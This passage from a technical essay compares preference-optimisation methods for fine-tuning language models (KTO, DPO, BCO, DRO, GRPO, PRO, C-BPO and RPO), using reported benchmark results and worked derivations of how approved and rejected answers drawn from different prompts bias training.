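Independent tests have not settled whether KTO or DPO is better. An early one, in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), nearly repeated the Zephyr experiment and got the opposite ranking. The paper introduced a rival method and used KTO and DPO as baselines, following Zephyr's recipe on Mistral-7B and then training on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, DPO won 12.5% of the time and KTO 9.1%. Ethayarajh and colleagues had reported 7.8% for DPO and 12.5% for KTO.

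The same paper also compares the two methods on a Mistral model that was already instruction-tuned, using training answers the model wrote itself. The gap nearly closed, with DPO ahead by 24.9% to 23.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and KTO ahead by 17.9% to 16.3% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. On the first model, DPO had led on Arena-Hard by 10.4% to 5.6%. So the starting model and the source of the answers can shift the result by more than the choice between KTO and DPO.

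KTO has done better on reasoning tasks. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems in maths, coding and logic, and added 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Training their 7-billion-parameter model, Eurus, on this data with KTO improved its performance, while DPO made it worse on most tests. With DPO, its score fell from 20.0% to 8.3% on LeetCode programming problems and from 32.6% to 28.3% on the MATH benchmark, though it improved on problems that allowed several attempts with feedback.

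Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward of the correct solutions, which tended to be higher in models that reasoned better. DPO can widen the gap within a pair while both answers become less likely, as Razin and colleagues showed with one-word answers. This does more harm in maths than in conversation, because a pleasant reply has many good alternatives, while most alternatives to a correct proof are wrong. KTO trains the model directly to raise the probability of each approved answer, which gives some protection against this problem.

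The pattern does not hold for every task with a right answer. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which both methods used the same pool of computer programs as training data, sorted by whether the programs passed their tests. The two methods' scores differed by at most 1.2 percentage points on each of seven measures of coding ability.

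Learning rates (the size of each training step) make all these comparisons harder to interpret. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. At the start of training, KTO's gradient for each answer is half the size of DPO's (a factor of β/4 compared with β/2), although common optimisers such as AdamW remove much of that difference by rescaling gradients. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead halved the rate for KTO, because higher rates made training worse. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used one rate for both methods but different values of β.

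| Source | DPO learning rate | KTO learning rate | KTO relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, most experiments | DPO's default | the same | 1× |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, advice for 8-billion-parameter models | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 | 10× |
| *GAW-PO* | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.5× |
| *Decomposing the Delta* | 0.00000005 | 0.00000005 | 1× |

A twentyfold range in the relative learning rate is large enough to decide many comparisons. But it does not easily explain the reversal on AlpacaEval 2, because Ethayarajh's team gave KTO a lower rate in their experiments than they recommend, and KTO still won. KTO also has more settings to adjust than DPO, with two class weights as well as β. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that these extra settings favour KTO when researchers tune them.

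KTO's measured lead over DPO also depends on the judge. For the Mistral models trained on OpenAssistant, KTO led by 5 points when GPT-4 was the judge, which was not statistically significant. When human annotators judged 214 answers from each model, KTO led by 11 points (72.9% to 62.1%), which was statistically significant. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of individual verdicts.

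Automatic judges can disagree even more with one another. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapted KTO to image generators and compared the resulting model with a published one trained by an image version of DPO. Five automatic judges all favoured the KTO model, but its win rate ranged from 51.6% to 78.4% depending on the judge.

Some recent results that look like wins over paired training do not come from comparisons with DPO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) applies KTO to a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Computing the exact probability of an answer is impractical for such a model, so the method, ELBO-KTO, hides random words, measures how well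 the model recovers them, and uses the resulting lower bound on the log-probability (the ELBO).

ELBO-KTO also drops the mismatched prompts. Its reference point is the average implicit reward of the labelled answers in the batch, which needs no extra computation. Using this reference point raised win rates by 5 to 9 points in three settings, compared with using none.

A judge model preferred the tuned model to its starting point, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another, with ties split equally. These figures show that KTO improved the model, but Jindal and colleagues did not train a DPO version on the same data, so it is unclear whether DPO would have improved it more. They report lower win rates (57.2% and 60.3%) for LLaDA-1.5, which other researchers trained on about 350,000 pairs, but warn that the amount and kind of data were too different for a fair comparison.

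Their most useful finding for anyone collecting unpaired labels is that removing approved answers hurt performance much more than removing rejected ones, even though they adjusted the weights so that both classes counted equally in the loss.

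## Correcting for approved and rejected answers that come from different prompts

If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up clicks will be for writing and most of its thumbs-down clicks will be for code. This is *prompt mismatch*, where the approved and rejected answers come from different mixes of prompts. The KTO experiments mostly used data without this mismatch.

Two methods from 2024 correct for the difference in prompts. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) reweights the rejected answers so that they represent the same mix of prompts as the approved answers. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) learns a separate baseline for each prompt.

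### When every label on a prompt is the same

The damage is easiest to see with one prompt that has only two possible answers, a and b. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of ½, β is 1 and the reference point is zero. The simplest way to train on good-or-bad labels is to treat the implicit reward r̂ as the score of a binary classifier, with a loss of −log σ(r̂) for an approved answer and −log σ(−r̂) for a rejected one. This is KTO with DPO's log-sigmoid curve, a variant that scored close to DPO when the data came from split pairs.

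Let p be the tuned model's probability of a, so that r̂(a) = log 2p and r̂(b) = log 2(1 − p). If users approve a and reject b, the loss falls steadily as p rises, and training moves the model towards a, as it should. If they approve both, the total loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{2p}\Big)+\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{2(1-p)}\Big)=\log\Big(1+\frac{3}{4p(1-p)}\Big).$$

This is lowest at p = ½, where it equals log 4. Even if a is excellent and b only acceptable, so that anyone who saw them together would choose a, the two approvals train the model to give them equally often. They can even weaken an existing preference for a. If the reference model put 80% probability on a, the minimum would be at about 62%.

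If users reject both answers, the total is

$$\log(1+2p)+\log\big(1+2(1-p)\big)=\log\big(3+4p(1-p)\big).$$

The loss is now highest at p = ½, where it is again log 4, and falls to log 3 at either extreme. A model that starts slightly in favour of one answer therefore drifts towards always giving it, even if that answer is the worse one. Moving the reference point to another fixed value changes the heights of both curves, but the first still has its minimum at p = ½ and the second still has its maximum there.

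Real models can also write other answers, so we add a third, unlabelled answer, c. We assume the reference model gives each of the three answers a probability of ⅓.

| Labels on a and b | Lowest loss with two answers | Lowest loss with an unlabelled c |
|---|---|---|
| a approved, b rejected | All probability on a | All probability on a |
| Both approved | 50% each | 50% each, none on c |
| Both rejected | All on a or all on b | All on c |

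The answer c loses all its probability with two approvals, even if it is a better answer that nobody saw, and gains all the probability with two rejections, even if it is gibberish.

Same-prompt pairs give each prompt as many approved answers as rejected ones. Real feedback rarely has two labels on exactly the same prompt, because users mostly type a prompt only once. But a model shares its weights between similar prompts, so an imbalance between approvals and rejections can affect a whole subject. Suppose there are 1,000 approvals and 1,000 rejections. Writing answers receive 800 of the approvals and 200 of the rejections, and coding answers receive the rest. If every label pushes equally hard, anything that coding answers have in common, such as attempting to write the program at all, receives 600 more pushes down than up.

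### Classification as an upper bound on DPO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the same classification loss and connect it to DPO. For any two numbers s and t,

$$\sigma(s)\,\sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}+e^{-t}+e^{-(s+t)}}<\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+t)}}=\sigma(s+t).$$

Take negative logs, which reverses the inequality, and let s = r̂(x, y_w) − δ and t = δ − r̂(x, y_l), where δ is any reference point. The δs cancel in the sum, leaving

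$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)<-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The left side is the DPO loss. The right side is the classification loss on the same two answers, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on the DPO loss. The classification loss is the sum of one term for the approved answer and one for the rejected answer, so we can average the first over all approved answers and the second over all rejected answers without knowing which answers belong together.

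The ceiling is tightest when δ is halfway between the two implicit rewards, because that minimizes the sum of the two extra terms in the denominator, e^(−s) and e^(−t). Suppose the approved answer has an implicit reward of 3 and the rejected one has 1. The DPO loss is then 0.13. The classification loss is 1.36 with δ = 0, mostly because the rejected answer's reward is above zero, and 0.63 with δ = 2. Jung and colleagues call this adjustment the reward shift. Unpaired data has no pairs to take midpoints of, so they average the implicit rewards of approved and rejected answers separately and set δ halfway between the two averages, smoothed over recent batches.

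The BCO paper also argues that KTO's reference point hinders training because it can't go below zero. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the log ratio between the tuned model and the reference model is the negative of a KL divergence. This average starts at zero and falls as the tuned model moves away from the reference model. A reference point that can't go below zero therefore keeps the average too high and the tuned model closer to its starting point than the data warrants. BCO's δ can fall below zero along with the average.

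But the shift δ is one number for all prompts, like the reference point in KTO. The midpoint that makes the bound tight differs from pair to pair, so δ can't match it separately for coding and writing prompts.

### Weighting the rejected answers

The proof has a condition that matters more for user feedback. Both terms come from the same prompt, so when a computer averages them over separate piles of data, the two piles must contain the same mix of prompts. Write p⁺(x) for the frequency of prompt x among the approved answers and p⁻(x) for its frequency among the rejected ones. The first version of BCO corrected a difference between them by importance weighting, a standard statistical method for making one sample stand in for another:

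$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCO}}=\mathbb E_{\text{approved}}\big[-\log\sigma(\hat r-\delta)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{rejected}}\left[\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}\big(-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r)\big)\right].$$

In the example, each rejected writing answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each rejected coding answer gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The 200 writing rejections then count as 800 and the 800 coding rejections as 200, which matches the proportions among the approvals, so approved and rejected coding answers have equal total weight in training.

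Nobody knows p⁺ and p⁻ for free text, but only their ratio matters, and a classifier can estimate it. Train the classifier to predict from a prompt alone whether its answer was approved. With equal numbers of approvals and rejections, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}=\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid x)}{P(\text{rejected}\mid x)}.$$

If a classifier gives a writing prompt an 80% chance of approval, the weight is the odds of approval, 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the numbers of approved and rejected answers differ, these odds are off by a constant factor, which changes the total weight on rejections but not the proportions between subjects. Jung and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector with a small text-embedding model (137 million parameters) and averaged the predictions of eight logistic regressions trained on different portions of the data.

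The weights make the data less informative. A common way to estimate how many equally weighted examples a weighted sample is worth is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 1,000² / (200 × 16 + 800 × 0.0625) ≈ 308, so the 1,000 weighted rejections carry about as much information as 308 unweighted ones. The number is this low because 200 writing answers hold most of the total weight.

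The method also assumes overlap, meaning that any kind of prompt that appears among the approvals must also appear among the rejections. If users approve every letter the model writes, there are no rejected letters to give more weight, and the imbalance stays. If users reject every program, p⁺(x) is zero for coding prompts, so the rejected programs get zero weight and training doesn't use the evidence that the model can't code.

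Even when the approved and rejected answers come from overlapping sets of prompts, the correction weakens training where the model most needs it. In the example, coding supplied half of all labels, but after weighting it supplies only a fifth of both the approvals and the rejections. A developer could instead weight the approvals to match the rejections, which would make coding 80% of both groups. Jung and colleagues tested this variant, called BCO-Reverse, on three datasets. It was the best variant on one but did worse than no weighting on another.

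Another variant weights each prompt by the uncertainty (entropy) of the classifier's prediction. In the example, this would weight writing and coding equally, since 80–20 and 20–80 are equally uncertain, and would give less weight only to prompts that nearly always get the same verdict. It still beat KTO and unweighted BCO, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from giving less weight to one-sided prompts and does not depend on matching the mixes of prompts behind approved and rejected answers.

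Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the company's open-source TRL library, still offers the weighting as an option and recommends it when the two sets of prompts differ a lot. By default, the software keeps every weight between 0.5 and 10 so that a few extreme values don't dominate. In the example, this limit would raise the coding weight from 0.25 to 0.5 and the effective number of rejections to about 42% of the actual number. Part of the mismatch would remain, because coding would make up a third of the weighted rejections but only a fifth of the approvals.

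### How BCO performed

Jung and colleagues tested the weighting on UltraFeedback, whose prompts come from several sources. In one experiment they varied the share of prompts that had both an approved and a rejected answer. On flan-v2-niv2, a set of conventional language tasks, KTO and unweighted BCO both ended up below the SFT model they had started from when the share was only 25%, while weighted BCO stayed above it. On conversations from ShareGPT, however, the weighting helped most when the share was high, which is odd if it works by correcting for a lack of overlap between the prompts of approved and rejected answers.

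A second experiment was closer to a deployed product. It used answers from one model at a time, counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, and let the mismatch between the prompts of approved and rejected answers arise naturally. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, conversational prompts had a fairly even mix of labels, while question-answering and FLAN tasks had far fewer approvals. Answers from Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-2-70b-chat formed two more datasets, and two base models were trained on each of the three. Weighted BCO beat unweighted BCO in all six cases. KTO failed to align the smaller base model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on either Llama dataset.

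KTO may have been at a disadvantage here, since every method used a learning rate of 0.000001 and KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO. Too low a rate would explain a small improvement, but not a result worse than SFT, like the one on the FLAN tasks.

They then added the two corrections to plain classification one at a time and compared StableLM's answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's:

| Training loss | Win rate |
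|---|---|
| Plain classification | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With prompt weighting | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

The prompt weighting contributes more than the shift (2.66 points compared with 1.57). Jung and colleagues say that combining the two gives a much larger improvement than either alone, but the combined gain of 3.98 points is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. The table has no margins of error, so some of these differences could be due to variation between runs.

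The reported figures for the classifiers conflict. In the table, the win rate rises from 14.60% with one logistic regression to 16.16% with eight, but in the text it rises from 21.59% to 25.09%. The table is more believable because its 16.16% matches the ablation above. The 2025 version doesn't resolve the conflict, because it defines BCO as classification plus the reward shift and leaves out the prompt weighting.

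That version, which Jung and colleagues presented at the main computational linguistics conference, adds experiments on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets of same-prompt pairs, BCO performed about as well as DPO, and KTO generally did worse. On HelpSteer2, where annotators had scored two answers to each prompt for helpfulness, BCO beat DPO with all four models. For BCO, Jung and colleagues labelled answers with the top score of 4 as thumbs-up and all others as thumbs-down.

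HelpSteer2 contains a naturally occurring example of the failure described earlier. Two answers with scores of 3 and 1 give DPO a clear preference but give BCO two rejections, yet BCO still outperformed DPO. A plausible reason is that BCO's labels also record that neither answer was good enough, which the pair doesn't. Two approvals could not occur, since only a score of 4 counted as approval and the team had removed ties. Both methods also trained on the same prompts, so the result is strong evidence for learning from absolute labels but little evidence about mismatched feedback.

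### Learning the missing constant

In DPO, β log Z(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, take the direct approach and train a second network to estimate it. For the best policy, reward equals implicit reward plus β log Z(x). Call the last term V(x), and penalise any departure from this equation:

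$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\pi,V)=\frac12\,\mathbb E\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The reward r can be binary, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, or a finer score. Separate networks compute π and V, and both train on the same loss. V estimates the expected reward on a prompt, so r − V is positive when an answer does better than expected and negative when it does worse. Training raises or lowers the answer's probability until its implicit reward matches r − V.

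Return to the prompt with two answers, with β = 1 and a uniform reference model. If a has a reward of 1 and b a reward of 0, there are two equations:

$$\log 2p=1-V,\qquad \log 2(1-p)=-V.$$

They have one solution, V = 0.62 and p = 0.73. If both answers are approved, the solution is V = 1 and the model keeps the reference model's probabilities, even if those were 80–20. If both are rejected, V = 0 and the model again stays the same. So DRO avoids both classification failures, provided the data contains both answers.

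Richemond and colleagues prove the general version. The best policy and its V give a loss of zero. Any policy and V with zero loss must satisfy the equation for every answer. This fixes each probability up to a factor e^(−V(x)/β), and since the probabilities must add up to one, only one value of V(x) is possible. The proof requires the data to contain every answer that the reference model could give. If a third answer, c, were unlabelled, probability could shift between c and the labelled answers a and b while V adjusted to keep the loss at zero.

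No real dataset meets this condition, and datasets with one answer per prompt fall far short of it. If a has a reward of 1 and b never appears, only the first equation remains. It has many exact solutions, including V = 1 and p = 0.5, V = 0.5 and p = 0.82, and V = 2 and p = 0.18. In the first, V absorbs the whole reward and the model learns nothing from the approval. In the last, the approved answer becomes less likely.

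This doesn't happen in practice because V is a network, not a list of separate numbers. If it can't memorise every prompt, it has to make similar predictions for similar prompts. In the mismatch example, users approved 80% of writing answers and 20% of coding answers. At the start of training, the best V that depends only on the subject would be 0.8 for writing and 0.2 for coding. Subtracting V gives an approved coding answer 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a rejected one 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

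The table compares three ways of using the labels, treating BCO's loss as linear and assuming that V has learned the subject averages. Each cell shows how strongly training pushes one answer up or down.

| Answers | Equal pushes | BCO with prompt weights | DRO with learned V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 approved coding answers | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| 800 rejected coding answers | −1 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 800 approved writing answers | +1 | +1 | +0.2 |
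| 200 rejected writing answers | −1 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Net push on coding | −600 | 0 | 0 |
| Net push on writing | +600 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the general push against code, but they weight the two subjects differently. Under BCO, the pushes on writing total 1,600 in size and those on coding total 400. Under DRO, both total 320, so DRO does not underweight coding, the weaker subject. It also needs no ratio that could become very large. However, DRO works only if V generalises at the right level. A V that memorised every prompt would remove the signal, and one that ignored the prompt would predict 0.5 everywhere and bring back the imbalance in the first column.

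### What the DRO experiments can show

Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback's scores and used PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO's answers beat the SFT model's 78.9% of the time at the smaller size and 81.5% at the larger, compared with 67.5% and 78.2% for KTO's. In direct comparisons, DRO beat KTO 63.4% of the time at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

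The comparison favours DRO in one respect, because DRO used the numerical scores while KTO got only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. The team tried three values of β for KTO and the largest, 5, worked best, so a larger one might have done better. They used an untuned β of 1 for DRO.

The test most relevant to mismatched prompts compared two versions of V, one that varies within the batch and one that takes a single value for the whole batch. In shorter training runs, the varying V won 76.6% of comparisons with SFT, and the single value won 72.1%. A policy-only version called DRO-P, which also relies on a batch-wide quantity, beat SFT but did worse than the full method. Separate values evidently help, but a shared value provides most of the improvement on this data.

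The advantage might be larger on user feedback with a strong mismatch, or it might vanish. UltraFeedback has several scored answers for each prompt, so V can memorise their average and still provide a sensible baseline. If a prompt has only one answer, V can memorise that answer's score, leaving the policy little to learn from it. Richemond and colleagues also found that a faster learning rate for V helped slightly, raising the win rate from 76.8% to 79.1% over a fiftyfold range. With one answer per prompt, faster learning could instead let V memorise more. They present DRO as a method for data with one answer per prompt, but their experiments don't test that case separately.

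The derivation of DRO-P shows why this correction is hard. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − r̂ over the answers to x. With that value substituted, the loss becomes the variance of r − r̂ among those answers. If a prompt has only one answer, the variance is zero whatever the policy, so there is nothing to learn from. Two answers are enough, and the loss then depends on the difference between their rewards, as in paired methods. DRO-P avoids the problem by computing the variance across a batch of different prompts, but this mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts.

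*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) raises a separate objection to DRO, which treats a whole answer as one action with one reward. Scores for the individual steps of a solution would therefore have to be added together, which loses the information about which step went wrong.

### Measuring a baseline by sampling

Developers who can generate new answers during training have another option. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method introduced with the DeepSeekMath model, samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them all and uses their average as the baseline. The settings for DeepSeek-R1 in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* have 16 answers per question. Each answer's advantage, which determines the direction and strength of its update, is

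$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 programs pass their tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct program gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't flatten the model's preferences or push probability towards untested text. Subtracting the group mean also removes any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to the same prompt.

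A cheaper alternative subtracts the average reward of a whole batch of different prompts. If the model gets 4 of 16 coding answers and 12 of 16 writing answers right, the batch average is 0.5. Coding answers then get four pushes up and twelve down, which looks like the mismatch problem again. For freshly sampled answers it is much less serious, because for any baseline b(x) that doesn't depend on the answer,

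$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0.$$

The model samples each answer in proportion to its probability, and the probabilities always add up to one, so the effect of a baseline cancels on average. A poor baseline makes individual updates noisier but does not change their average direction. When the answers come from an old log, they no longer follow the model's current probabilities, so the baseline's effect does not cancel. Richemond and colleagues stress that a wrong V biases the result in DRO. They prove a bound on the error in the final policy. The bound shrinks as V improves and as the final policy's probabilities approach those that produced the data.

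Dividing by the group's standard deviation, unlike subtracting its mean, changes how much the gap between a right and a wrong answer counts on each prompt. The standard deviation is 0.24 when 1 of 16 answers is correct and 0.5 when 8 are, so the gap counts about twice as much on the harder prompt. Weighting prompts this way is a choice that the rewards alone don't justify.

GRPO can't replace a method for thumbs-up data because it needs a score for every sampled answer, from a test suite or a reward model. The user who rated one answer isn't available to rate the other samples.

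### Later corrections

Some newer methods assume that preferred and non-preferred answers come from the same distribution of prompts. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), which trains on separate sets of the two, states this assumption explicitly. Its guarantees therefore don't cover feedback from a product whose users like its writing but dislike its code, because the preferred answers would come mostly from writing prompts and the non-preferred ones from coding prompts.

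Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, deal with the unlabelled answers. Let t be the difference between two answers' implicit rewards and q the chance that people prefer the first. Since log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, the expected DPO loss splits in two:

$$-q\log\sigma(t)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-t)=-\big(q-\tfrac12\big)t-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(t)+\log\sigma(-t)\big].$$

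Only the first part contains people's preferences, and it splits into a separate score for each answer. Guo and colleagues can therefore replace q − ½ with other feedback, such as a good-or-bad label or a rating, minus its average for the prompt. The second part pulls t towards zero, which keeps the tuned model near the reference model. Because it doesn't use preferences, a developer can apply it to unlabelled text.

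Ordinary DPO applies the second part only to the two answers in each pair, which is why both can lose probability together. The new method, PRO, adds what the paper calls a hyper response, which stands for all unlabelled texts together. Its probability is easy to compute as one minus the total for the labelled answers. In the example with a, b and c, two approvals or two rejections have scores of zero after subtracting their average, so the model stays at the reference probabilities and c keeps its probability of one third.

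That fixes the drift but discards the information that both answers were bad. The problem is worse for a prompt with a single label, because the label equals its own average and a strictly per-prompt score is therefore zero. Any useful baseline then has to come from other prompts, as in DRO. Guo and colleagues report that PRO performed about as well with one approved answer for every hundred rejected ones as with equal numbers. That result is impressive, but label counts can be uneven even when approved and rejected answers share the same prompts.

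Personalisation makes these problems harder to avoid. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-BPO, a method for training a model to write like one user. It treats the user's past texts as approved and other people's texts as rejected, although nobody has rejected them. Many of those texts are good, so training the model against all of them would also work against ordinary competence, such as knowing what a headline looks like.

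To correct for this, Ma and colleagues borrow from *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains classifiers when some examples are known positives and the rest are a mixture. Write ℓ⁺ for the loss that treats a text as approved and ℓ⁻ for the loss that treats it as rejected. With α as the estimated overlap between the user's preferences and everyone else's, the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{user}}[\ell^+]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb E_{\text{others}}[\ell^-]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{user}}[\ell^-]\Big).$$

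Suppose α is 0.4, and the average ℓ⁻ is 0.8 on other people's texts and 1.1 on the user's own. The part attributable to shared preferences is 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44, which leaves 0.36. Dividing this by 1 − α = 0.6 gives an estimated loss of 0.6 on texts that differ from the user's taste. The estimate is cut off at zero because a flexible model could otherwise overfit by driving it negative. The theory requires the other people's texts to include some drawn from the user's own distribution, but they don't, so Ma and colleagues treat α as an empirical correction rather than a true proportion.

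They also change BCO's reference point. Other users supply far more text than one person, and if a computer averages all the implicit rewards in a batch together, the larger group dominates. With 10 approved texts averaging 2 and 90 rejected texts averaging −1, the pooled average is −0.7, far below the midpoint of 0.5. C-BPO keeps a separate moving average for each group and takes the point halfway between them. The formula in the BCO paper already gives the two groups equal weight, so this criticism applies to implementations that pool the batch. Separate moving averages also help when a batch happens to contain few or no approved texts. (The batch average that Jindal and colleagues use for diffusion language models has no such protection.)

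Ma and colleagues report that C-BPO outperformed the other methods they tried, including KTO and BCO, on five writing tasks. They measured how many words and phrases the output shared with what the user wrote. Each task covers one type of writing, such as headlines or reviews, so the prompts are broadly similar, but people still write about different things. If the user reviews films and most other people review kitchen appliances, a model can score well on the training data by favouring words about films, without learning the user's style. Neither α nor the separate averages adjusts for what each person was writing about. The prompt weighting from the first version of BCO would adjust for this, but it would leave few comparable texts for a user with unusual interests.

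## Relative Preference Optimization: contrasting answers to related prompts

Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) takes its second answer from another prompt. It sets each approved answer in a training batch against every rejected answer in the same batch, and gives more weight to contrasts between prompts on similar subjects. Yin and colleagues developed it at about the same time as KTO, for both same-prompt pairs and unpaired labels. (Nvidia's Reward-aware Preference Optimization has the same abbreviation but is a different method.)

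The idea comes from research on human learning, which suggests that people learn by comparing successes with relevant failures. The paper gives the example of two prompts, a request to explain photosynthesis and a question about why sunlight matters for plant growth. Good answers to the two overlap, so a bad answer about sunlight might help a model learn what makes a good answer about photosynthesis.

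### The contrast matrix

Suppose a batch has M approved answers and N rejected ones. RPO builds a matrix with a row for each approved answer and a column for each rejected one. With r̂ for the implicit reward, as before, the score in row i and column j is

$$s_{ij}=\omega_{ij}\,\big[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r(x_j,y_{l,j})\big],$$

where ω is a weight. The loss averages over all the cells:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RPO}}=-\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma(s_{ij}).$$

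If the batch consists of same-prompt pairs, M equals N and the annotators' comparisons lie on the diagonal of the matrix. DPO trains only on the diagonal. RPO adds all the other contrasts, which no annotator judged. In the main experiments, each processor handled eight pairs at a time, giving 8 judged comparisons and 56 constructed ones. With unpaired labels, the matrix can be rectangular and may contain no judged comparisons.

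Yin and colleagues tried three ways of setting the weights:

- Uniform weighting gives every cell 1/N.
- Diagonal weighting gives each judged pair a fixed share α and divides the rest equally among the other cells in its row.
- Embedding weighting uses a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector (an embedding) that represents its meaning. The distance d between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

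The formula for embedding weights is

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{j'}e^{-d_{ij'}/\tau}}.$$

The temperature τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Take a batch of three pairs, on photosynthesis, sunlight and the parking fine from earlier. Suppose the two plant prompts are 0.3 apart, both are 1.0 from the parking prompt, and τ is 0.5. The weights are then:

| Approved answer | Rejected: photosynthesis | Rejected: sunlight | Rejected: parking letter |
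|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | 0.59 (judged) | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Sunlight | 0.33 | 0.59 (judged) | 0.08 |
| Parking letter | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 (judged) |

Before averaging, each cell raises the log-probability of its approved answer and lowers that of its rejected answer with a force of ωβσ(−s). Suppose β is 0.1 and the tuned model's log ratio to the reference model is 10 higher for the approved answer than for the rejected one in all three cells of the top row. The force is then 0.021 for the judged pair, 0.014 for the contrast with the sunlight answer and 0.004 for the contrast with the letter.

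### Weights that must add up to one

Because the weights in a row add up to one, they depend on what else is in the batch. If a batch of unpaired labels has an approved parking letter and only one rejected answer, about sunlight, the contrast between the two gets the full weight of 1. If no prompts in a batch are related, the weights are nearly uniform.

This limits how well RPO can correct prompt mismatch. In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 approved answers were about writing, and 800 of the 1,000 rejected answers were about coding. If each approved answer's weight fell only on rejected answers about the same subject, the rejected coding answers would have a total weight of 200, the same as under BCO's prompt weighting. But Yin and colleagues used τ = 0.75 for unpaired data, which gives a prompt at distance 1 about 26% of the weight of an identical prompt. Even if all prompts on one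 subject were identical and the two subjects were at distance 1, about half the weight for each approved writing answer would fall on rejected coding answers. In a large batch early in training, coding answers would get 200 pushes up and the equivalent of 598 pushes down. The imbalance would fall from 600 to 398, a reduction of only about a third.

The experiments don't test such a case. For the unpaired setting, Yin and colleagues split same-prompt pairs and shuffled the answers, much as in the KTO experiments, so the approved and rejected answers came from the same set of prompts.

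### When similar prompts need opposite answers

Yin and colleagues say that in the photosynthesis example, RPO treats an answer rejected for the sunlight prompt as less suitable for the photosynthesis prompt too. The formula doesn't do this, because it computes how likely the model is to give that answer only for the sunlight prompt. Anything the model learns about one prompt from the other has to come through weights the prompts share, as in DPO and KTO.

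The difference matters when similar prompts need opposite answers. Suppose one user asks "Can my dog eat carrots?" and another "Can my dog eat grapes?" The right answers are yes and no, since grapes can poison dogs. The prompts differ by only one word, so an embedding model would probably place them close together, and RPO would then give a high weight to contrasts between their answers.

One constructed pair contrasts the approved "yes" about carrots with the rejected "yes" about grapes. The loss makes "yes" more likely after the carrot prompt and less likely after the grape prompt, which is right in both cases. If the method worked as the paper's explanation suggests, it would also wrongly discourage "yes" about carrots.

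The model may still learn little from this contrast. If its internal representations of the two prompts are nearly the same, raising the probability of "yes" after one also raises it after the other, so the two updates mostly cancel. The remaining update acts on the features that distinguish grapes from carrots, which are the ones that need training. But if the model barely separates the prompts, this update will be small even with a high similarity weight.

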